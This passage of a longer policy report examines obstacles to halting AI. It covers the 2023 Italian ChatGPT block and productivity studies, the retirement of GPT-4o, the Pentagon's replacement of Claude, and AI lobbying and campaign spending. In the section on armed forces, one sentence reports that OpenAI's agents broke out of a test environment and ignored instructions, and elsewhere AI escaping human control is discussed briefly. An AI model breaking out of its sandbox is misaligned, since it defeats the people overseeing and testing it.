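Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT is the closest a government has come to switching off AI that people already used, apart from the order to remove Claude from the Pentagon. On March 20 OpenAI discovered a flaw that had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority decided that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and on March 31 OpenAI cut off everyone with an Italian internet address. OpenAI restored service on April 28, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data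 for training.

The block was unexpected, so economists could compare people in Italy with similar people elsewhere. Two teams studied programmers, because GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, publicly records much of what they do. The most dramatic result is from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered.

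The same economists have since replaced that paper with one that finds no such fall. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares the four working days before the block with the first four after it, for more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days after the block, perhaps because they no longer lost time to the chatbot's wrong answers. The clearest loss was in closing "issues", which are mostly bug reports and requests. On an average day 1.4% of users closed one, and the block reduced this by about 0.45 percentage points.

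Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. Italian programmers produced 6.4% less while ChatGPT was blocked than they otherwise would have. The loss was concentrated among the newest quarter of users, whose output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. The output of more experienced users did not change significantly.

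The two papers therefore disagree about whether beginners gained or lost. Bonabi and colleagues point to the other paper's short window, since people write software over weeks. The short window cannot be the whole explanation, because their own estimate for the first week, which includes the same four working days, already shows overall output down about 8%. The papers also use different comparison countries and definitions of a beginner. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did in a week. A beginner could therefore have been active on more days but produced less.

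*Beyond Code* estimates that programmers' output was about 8% down in the first week of the block, almost back to normal in the third, and 7% down again in the fourth. These weekly estimates are imprecise, but they do not show programmers steadily adapting, and they do not support the idea that everyone had found a way around the block within days.

Some people clearly tried to get around the block. Google searches for VPNs, which disguise a user's location, jumped after it began, as did use of Tor, a network that also hides location. Many companies forbid such tools on their devices, so office workers had fewer ways around the block than freelancers at home. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, remained available for a fee. Output fell by 5.2% in projects in languages that Copilot fully supports and by 8.5% in projects in languages it does not. Copilot may have reduced the loss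 a little, but the difference between the two declines is well within the margin of error.

The two teams also disagree about whether rival chatbots were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues write that neither had launched in Europe. Bard, at least, did not launch there until July 2023.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the block, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, which suggests that investors found the companies harder to assess.

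*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found that the Italian firms most exposed to AI lost around 9% of their value relative to less exposed ones, while the Italian market as a whole did not move significantly. Four weeks without ChatGPT cannot explain a loss that large, because a month's profit is a tiny part of a company's value. The shares also did not rebound in the two months after service returned. Investors may have concluded that Italy would regulate AI more strictly in future.

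Losing AI today would probably hurt more than these studies suggest. When the block began, ChatGPT had been public for only four months. People expected it back soon, and the block covered only one product in one country, whereas a halt on use would also remove the alternatives.

### Four days without AI, and a few hours

In a more recent small experiment in South Korea, Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users of chatbots based on large language models to work without them for four days and keep a diary (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026). Six were students, and the others included a junior software developer and an English teacher.

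The participants went back to using search engines, which they now found laborious, and to asking other people for help, though they hesitated to bother them. Some later said that the human help had been better. They also accepted lower standards. One student, who normally had ChatGPT correct every English email to a professor, decided that perfect English was unnecessary. Others dropped tasks or put them off until the study ended. The teacher adjusted her schedule or worked overtime.

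Four days is too short to show whether the frustration would have faded. People who know the AI is coming back can wait, but after a lasting withdrawal they would have to relearn the task, pay someone else or give it up. The study probably also missed some of the people who would have struggled most. One student said she would not have taken part if she had been given a coding assignment that week, because she had never written code without ChatGPT.

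The participants felt they were losing out partly because other people still had AI. One said that anyone who doesn't use AI is "the only one losing out". If everybody lost AI at once, that disadvantage would disappear, although the work would still take longer. The same is true of countries. Matteo Salvini, then Italy's deputy prime minister, complained that the 2023 block would leave Italy behind the rest of Europe.

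Outages take AI away from everyone at once, but usually for only a few hours. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT unreachable. Oh and colleagues note that news coverage emphasized how much workers had come to rely on it. Measurements of lost output are scarce, and such a short outage is weak evidence of how much people depend on AI, because most can postpone a task for a few hours. But substitutes can fail together. Claude went down in the same outage, so switching to a rival chatbot did not necessarily help.

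### The protests over GPT-4o

AI companies also withdraw models themselves. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model. Many users protested, even though the new model was generally more capable and they didn't have to install anything to use it. Some had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its warm manner and thought of it as a companion. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

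In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, and this time it went ahead despite new protests. The company said that by then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. That figure understates how many people wanted it, because only paying users could select it, and most users do not pay. Still, the great majority of GPT-4o's former users seem to have adapted within six months.

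When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, most people lost little in practice, but users were angry enough that the company reversed its decision in less than a week. A government that switched off a popular model could expect a similar reaction and would have no better model to offer instead. A halt on training, however, would give companies less reason to retire popular models, since OpenAI removed GPT-4o because it had built a successor.

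### Lost skills and rebuilt workplaces

People become more dependent on AI if they lose the skills to manage without it, or never learn them. All ten participants in a study by Oh and colleagues said AI had hindered their skills, and one, a junior developer, described himself as someone who "can't even catch a bug". Self-reports are weak evidence, since people may blame AI for the loss of skills they never had.

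Experiments on losing access to AI have had mixed results. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 university students for a week, some using ChatGPT and some not, and then took it away. The users lost the extra creativity they had gained but did not end up less creative than when they started, though their ideas remained unusually similar to one another. Bonabi and colleagues cite a more worrying result from an experiment by Bastani and others: students who had learned with AI did worse on a later exam than students who had never had it.

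AI can also build skills. While Italy blocked ChatGPT, programmers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though this result is only weakly significant. A programmer who learned a language with ChatGPT's help may keep some of that knowledge after losing access to it.

Few firms have gone as far as the bank that replaced its fraud investigators. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, reports that 66% of users relied on AI solely to assist with tasks and that only 2% of firms said AI had reduced employment. Yet firms that used AI in more of their functions, or invested more in operating it, were more likely to have cut jobs. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if deeper use gradually replaces the people who could take the work back when an AI service is lost.

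The St. Louis Fed researchers also found that workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. If they are right, most firms would still have nearly all their staff in 2029, but because 0.7% is an average, some departments could have lost everyone who knew how to do the work without AI.

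### Governments that need AI more than workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work, that need weakens, and people lose influence even if no AI tries to seize power. Each step may look sensible to those taking it, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge falls behind one that does not. David Krueger, who argues for stopping AI now, co-wrote the paper.

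*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a related argument and takes its name from the "resource curse" of oil-rich countries. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its citizens' education and health, because its income does not depend on their work. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to treat people similarly once AI produces most of the wealth. Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, shows that the curse is avoidable. Drago and Laine also predict that companies will replace junior employees first and then work upward.

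If these arguments are right, a government that waited until AI companies supplied most of its revenue could not switch AI off without losing the money that pays for pensions and the police. Workers would also have less power to force a halt, because a strike achieves little when employers no longer need the strikers. That is a problem for Sterri and Skjelbred's hope that a labor movement could win a ban. Unemployed people could still vote for a halt, but if taxes on AI supported them, they might want AI to continue.

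Nearly all of this is a forecast. Personal income and payroll taxes still bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about a tenth. The clearest early sign is some evidence, from Carollo and colleagues, that AI is affecting people early in their careers. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. An oil state can sell its oil abroad even if its citizens are poor, whereas AI companies that sell mainly to households and ordinary businesses need customers with money to spend.

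## Military reliance and the order to remove Claude from the Pentagon

Armed forces have two reasons to resist a halt. Soldiers and analysts come to rely on the AI they already have and would object to losing it during a war or crisis, which is mainly a problem for a halt on use. Each state also fears that if its own laboratories stop, a rival will keep improving its AI, and this fear applies even to a halt on training alone.

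### How armed forces use AI

The US military uses commercial frontier models on both classified and unclassified networks. Its uses include targeting weapons, planning operations and analyzing information, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Many of these uses run through the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform from the software company Palantir. For unclassified work, the Pentagon has a portal called GenAI.mil. The portal already offered Google's Gemini, and officials announced they were adding ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

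Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If the 50 planners worked 40-hour weeks, AI has reduced 4,000 hours of work to four. Palantir sells the software, so he may be overstating the time saved. Even if the job now takes 40 hours, a command that lost its AI would have to find dozens of planners who have since moved to other work.

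Elsewhere the military relies on AI much less. One official said that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home, because GenAI.mil did not let staff build agents or connect AI to their email. But Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes another official who refuses to look at any staff work that has not been through AI at least once.

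Much less is public about the Chinese military's use of AI. It has made "intelligentized" warfare an official goal, but outsiders learn about its progress mostly from research papers, purchase notices and arms fairs. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese military described an intelligence tool they had built on Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download. In 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI. These examples show what the Chinese military is testing or would like to have, but they reveal little about how much its units depend on AI. Because American planners cannot find out, they have reason to assume the worst.

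### The dispute over Claude

In late 2024 Claude became the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon. Anthropic announced a $200 million defense contract in July 2025. By early 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for all lawful purposes, as it wanted, because Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

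A senior official complained that these two categories had large gray areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate every use or have Claude unexpectedly block one. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the official said the Pentagon was considering every option but would need "an orderly replacement" for Anthropic.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage or spying.

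Within hours of the February order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The war with Iran began at about the same time, and the military kept using Claude in it despite the blacklisting.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it (Fortune, *Judge*, 2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government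 users asked, according to Stanciuc (*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had apparently not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude again.

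### How long it took to replace Claude

In March, people who knew the Pentagon's systems gave very different estimates of how long the replacement would take. A source close to Palantir said swapping one model for another was simple, and Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says the swap would take minutes. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start moving off the Claude products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, thought certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

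The estimates differ because they cover different parts of the job. Installing another model is quick, but security reviewers must approve it before it can be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says that even Microsoft Office takes many months to install there. Developers also have to rebuild what they made around the old model. Maven, for instance, contained many prompts and automated tasks that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

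Users then have to learn which mistakes the new model tends to make, because every model has its own. People who have used one for months know which answers to check twice. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

Many users did not want to switch. Staff and contractors told Reuters that Claude was better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff delayed the change while they finished projects that used Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Others obeyed because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this", and went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

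On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Maven had moved "months ago", and he expected the rest to follow by the end of September. The six-month deadline fell on August 27 if counted from Hegseth's order, or in early September if counted from the designation. The Pentagon seems to have used the later date, since TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reports that an Air Force laboratory's September 1 cutoff was earlier than the Pentagon's. So the Pentagon apparently missed its deadline for the last tenth of the work, but only by a few weeks if Michael's schedule held.

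On October 11 Sankar said that Claude had "already been replaced" and that operations were not affected. The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar and Michael both have reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar's company, Palantir, makes money by letting customers switch between models. The staff who called the change wasteful were not neutral either, since many had built their own tools on Claude.

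Still, if Michael is right about Maven, the military's best-known AI system changed models in less than half the time Saunders had suggested. Saunders may have been describing the normal procedure, which officials can probably speed up when the defense secretary sets a deadline. The change also didn't require replacing any hardware, whereas crews have spent years removing Huawei equipment from American phone networks.

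### Switching suppliers and losing AI

The Pentagon replaced one AI supplier with several others, so its experience is a guide to how disruptive it is to switch suppliers, not to do without AI. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report without AI, two with Claude and three with Claude's replacement. Switching adds one hour to each report, plus the time needed to rebuild tools and learn the new model. Losing AI altogether would add eight hours to each report. Of the people described here, only the staff who went back to Excel experienced something like losing AI altogether.

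A halt on use would take away all of Claude's substitutes at once, leaving the whole force without a replacement. A halt only on training would be easier on the military than the order to remove Claude was, because the Pentagon could keep the models it has. Operators would also have time to learn those models' faults instead of starting again with each release. The military would not get the next model, and how much that matters depends mostly on whether its rivals get one.

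Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, because that model might not have "kept up with the frontier", which would have left American forces with an inferior tool. A government this worried about one supplier falling behind will object even more to stopping its whole industry while China's continues.

The Pentagon now has several suppliers and can lose any one of them without much trouble, so a laboratory that paused alone or refused to allow certain uses would have little influence over it. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the order because none of its work depended on a single supplier. But neither organization has become less dependent on AI as a whole. If commanders trust their supply more, they may use AI for more tasks and keep fewer people who can do the work without it.

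The case does show that political leaders can withdraw an AI system the military relies on. They took Claude away as a war was starting, even though many users considered it the best tool available, and most of the users complied. However, Trump and Hegseth did this to free military AI from restrictions, and OpenAI had offered a replacement within hours. Their willingness to give up Claude is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a halt that kept better AI from everyone.

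### Military exemptions

If lawmakers exempted the armed forces from a halt, it would probably face less resistance from generals and from politicians who do not want to look weak on defense. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows how such a compromise can fall short. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground nuclear tests would need, so they banned tests everywhere except underground. They agreed in less than two weeks of talks, and the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But it did not stop the arms race. Most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after it, nearly all of them underground.

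The effect of a military exemption for AI would depend largely on what it covered. Letting armies run existing models would do little to weaken a halt on training, since such a halt lets everyone else run them too. Letting armies train more capable models could defeat the purpose of the halt, because a system that escapes human control is just as dangerous if a defense ministry built it. Secrecy would also keep out independent evaluators who might notice a problem. And since no country could see what its rival was training under the exemption, each would have a reason to train as much as its own exemption allowed.

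Losing civilian funding would limit a military program exempt from a halt, which might then advance more slowly than the industry does now. Civilian customers and investors pay for nearly all frontier development, and armed forces buy the results cheaply. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth $200 million, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect capital spending of more than $700 billion this year. If a halt ended civilian development, taxpayers would have to fund any military development that continued.

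That is a reason to expect some benefit even from a halt with a broad military exemption. But the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense, and could move much of that money to AI if it feared falling behind. This might lead to the government-run race that Leicht worries about, with fewer companies and less public information about what they were building.

### Why armed forces might accept limits

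Military leaders have their own reasons to fear advanced AI, since they need weapons that follow orders. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested partly on this concern. Justice Department lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the military cannot evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware. The models that replaced Claude have the same problem. A general who distrusts a model because its maker might restrict it has even more reason to distrust one that might ignore everyone's instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test environment in July.

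Part of the national security establishment already favors limits. Seventeen former officials, including former intelligence director Avril Haines and former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They argued that a lawful process would have considered the risks of the two uses Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*). Governments have also accepted some limits, as when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

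These limits all concern how armies use AI, though, and none slows its development. Fear of losing control could even increase military spending on AI if generals decided to build their own models, which they would understand better. That fear would make a joint halt more likely only if both governments believed that neither could control the next generation of systems. A government that thought it had solved the problem would expect to gain by continuing.

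Each side would also need a way to check that the other had stopped. The best precedent for inspections inside a rival's military sites is START, a series of treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first in 1991. Under a later treaty, New START, each country could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Inspectors chose a missile, and their hosts opened its nose and let them count the warheads, which stayed under covers to hide their design.

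These inspections showed that two hostile states can open some of their most secret bases to each other without revealing everything inside. START also resembled a training-only halt in that each country kept a large arsenal in service. But verifying limits on training is technically harder than counting warheads, because a missile is a large object at a known base, while the same chips can train a new model or run an old one.

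START could also tolerate more cheating than an AI treaty could. A country that hid ten extra warheads gained almost nothing against a rival with more than a thousand. Secretly training a much better AI might give a country a large advantage, so inspectors would need to catch nearly every large violation early.

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

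The first START treaty also took nine years to negotiate, with a long interruption when relations were at their worst. An AI treaty that took as long would be ready to sign in 2035. Governments can move faster when frightened. They signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but they managed it by leaving out the tests whose ban would have required inspections.

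## Lobbying, campaign money and share ownership

Armed forces can object to a halt from inside the government, but AI companies have to persuade politicians from outside, so they hire lobbyists and fund election campaigns. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a few companies can often win this way against a much larger public.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a halt would cost three AI companies $100 billion each, and that the added safety would be worth $3,000 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain about $1 trillion, more than three times what the companies would lose. But each company has enough at stake to fund a campaign against the halt on its own. Most citizens give nothing to the campaign for it, because a $100 donation would hardly change the result and they would be just as safe if other people paid.

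The incentive to pay grows with the value of the companies. An investor who owns 1% of a $100 billion company, and expects a halt to halve its value, stands to lose $500 million. A $25 million donation is then worthwhile only if it makes a halt at least 5 percentage points less likely. If the company is worth $1 trillion, that threshold falls to 0.5 percentage points. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the revenue of the American AI market at about $41 billion in 2025, and reports that by some measures it has passed $100 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion.

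### Lobbying

Anthropic spent a record $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI spent a record $1 million (Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026)). In the second quarter they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million, together about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Quartz (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes another spike in the third quarter, when both political parties were criticizing the industry and more regulation looked likely.

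Older technology companies still spend more, but not all of them are increasing their budgets much. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), but barely more than the $5.8 million it had spent a year before (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). Nvidia's budget grew sevenfold in a year to $4.9 million (*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*).

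Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That is less than 5% of the $2.8 billion in fees that LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* lists for all such firms that year. The AI total also includes much work unrelated to stopping regulation. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says Anthropic has concentrated on export controls and safety standards, and OpenAI on copyright, energy and data centers.

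These are tiny sums for companies worth $1 trillion. The third-quarter spike suggests that lobbying rises when companies feel threatened, so they would probably spend many times as much if Congress seriously considered a halt.

### The committees and their donors

The companies' executives and investors have put much more money into elections. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. (This is separate from what campaigns of all kinds spend on ads made with AI.)

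The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. It started in August 2025, and by April 2026 it had announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026)). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. These three sources supplied about half the money, which roughly fits Olson's prediction that in a small group, the members with the most at stake pay most of the cost.

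Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a linked nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the super PAC network. A smaller committee, the Guardrails Alliance, also campaigns for stronger rules. In July a group of OpenAI employees said they would give it more than $200,000.

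AI committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). The table lists some of the races where they spent the most or opposed each other. The results and several of the amounts come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | Spending by AI committees | Result |
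|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
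| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques won the primary but lost the general election |

### Whether the money changed results

The win rates that committees like to quote don't show whether their money affected the results. A committee that backs 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning will see about 19 of them win, even if its money has no effect. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, as had every candidate Public First had backed except Bores, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

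Close races are a better test of a committee's influence than its overall record. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the November general election, mainly on safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI committees had gone to contested general election races.

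Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI, was the industry's main target. His defeat was not clearly a victory for Leading the Future, because Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Unlike Bores, Lasher supports a moratorium on data centers. In an article posted by Encode, the policy writer Dean Ball suggested that this could make Lasher worse for the industry than Bores.

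The general election results are even weaker evidence of the effect of AI money, because Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Most Republicans in the closest races lost, whether the faction supporting them wanted light regulation or strong safeguards. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that billionaires with no particular interest in AI policy also lost expensive races. AI money was not enough to overcome a bad year for the candidates' party, but nobody can tell from the results alone whether it gained them a point or two.

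A researcher could compare each candidate's result with forecasts made before the committee started spending, or with the results of similar candidates who received nothing. But committees choose their races. Supporting likely winners makes money look more effective than it is, while supporting allies in trouble makes it look less effective. In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt reduced this problem by studying House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, and found that spending had very little effect on the result.

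Campaign spending can influence politicians even if it never changes who wins. A legislator who saw a committee spend $8 million against Bores might quietly decide not to introduce a similar bill. A researcher could look for this effect by checking whether legislators facing difficult primaries sponsored fewer AI bills after June than colleagues in safe seats did. White thinks that Fairshake's influence in Congress came largely from fear of such spending, and that its defeats in November have weakened that influence.

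The spending may also have hurt the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that ads paid for by AI and crypto committees in the Illinois primaries only occasionally referred to either industry. The committees themselves still became an issue. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concludes that the money made AI more visible to voters. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". By October, Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

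### Stock market listings

Anthropic filed draft papers with the US securities regulator on June 1, 2026, to go public. It had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and OpenAI later filed as well, according to Fudan University's analysts. Both companies filed confidentially, but Anthropic has since published its prospectus.

A listing would let smaller shareholders challenge a decision to stop in court. Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. That gives directors a good legal defense for a pause, especially as courts rarely overrule an informed decision by directors with no personal interest in it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. At a private company they need to own 2% of the shares, which at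 Anthropic's valuation would cost about $19 billion, but at a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough.

Far more investors could therefore sue over a halt, although some might also sue the company for neglecting safety. People who own no shares cannot sue under this rule, however much danger they think the company puts them in. Shareholders who bought because the prospectus promised better models might also claim that it had misled them, though the company could answer that it had warned them of existential risks.

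Lawsuits may matter less than the daily share price. A listed company whose shares collapse finds it harder to raise money and to keep employees it pays partly in shares. But a listing also lets those employees sell their shares. Someone whose savings are all in Anthropic shares has a strong personal reason to oppose a halt, and selling the shares and investing the money elsewhere would remove most of that reason.

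If Anthropic were listed, pension and index funds would give many voters a financial stake in it. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, so millions of savers would own a little of Anthropic without deciding to. A retiree with $100,000 in such a fund, 1% of it in Anthropic, would lose $500 if a halt cut Anthropic's share price in half, but $10,000 if the halt took 10% off the whole market. The larger loss hardly depends on whether Anthropic is listed, because savers already own Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

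The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-held stock, so most voters would lose little directly if a halt lowered share prices. Politicians would still worry about a market crash, and the voters with the most to lose are also the most likely to donate to campaigns.

Widely spread ownership could make a halt easier to accept. A fund that owns every AI company gains nothing when one takes customers from another, but a disaster would damage everything else it owns. It has more reason than a founder to want all the companies to slow down together. Fund managers rarely use their shareholder votes to push for this, though, partly because clients judge them on recent returns.

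### A divided industry

AI companies are not united against regulation. Nearly 1,400 of their employees asked the US government for tools to pace development. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, told NPR that the contest between the committees "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (WYSU (2026)).

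Employees have also affected where the money goes. Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million. OpenAI staff complained that the company's leaders were trying to block regulation, and in June Brockman told them he had no plans to give the other $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Ten days earlier, OpenAI had announced that no outside political group spoke for it. Frontier laboratories depend on a few thousand people who could easily find other jobs, so they have more reason than most employers to respond to staff complaints.

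The two networks disagree about safety rules and state laws, but neither supports a halt, and donors to both would lose heavily if frontier development stopped. Anthropic helped fund the campaign for stronger safeguards, but its chief executive calls a pause undesirable. Companies that now fund opposing networks might unite against a proposal for a halt.

Some critics think the companies support a slowdown only because it would help them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public, often by keeping out competitors. He had already argued in June that Anthropic wanted the government to protect its position and suppress cheaper open models. In the Fudan University analysis, Holger Mueller of Constellation Research asks whether Anthropic wanted to halt its competitors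 or slow them while it regrouped. Before Altman supported the slowdown, he had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

A short pause could be profitable for the leading AI companies. A company might earn $20 billion a year from its existing models and spend $15 billion of it training better ones to keep rivals from overtaking it. If everyone had to stop training, the company could keep its customers and save the $15 billion. Ordinary companies that agreed among themselves to stop improving their products would risk prosecution as a cartel. Audits and licenses can also favor large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers.

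The charge of regulatory capture fits licensing and brief pauses much better than it fits the indefinite halt that MIRI wants. The American AI market earned $41 billion last year, but investors value two companies at nearly $1 trillion each because they expect enormous growth. A long halt would destroy much of that value.

The critics have a stronger argument about timing. A company that warns of its models' extraordinary power just before it sells shares is also advertising itself. Anthropic's six-week training delay is some evidence of sincerity because it required a sacrifice, but a small one for a reputation that helps sell both shares and software. Still, a selfish motive does not make a proposal wrong. Lawmakers can check whether its details favor the proposer, for instance by asking whether small developers would need licenses for models that pose little danger.

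### Why Barnett calls company influence reversible

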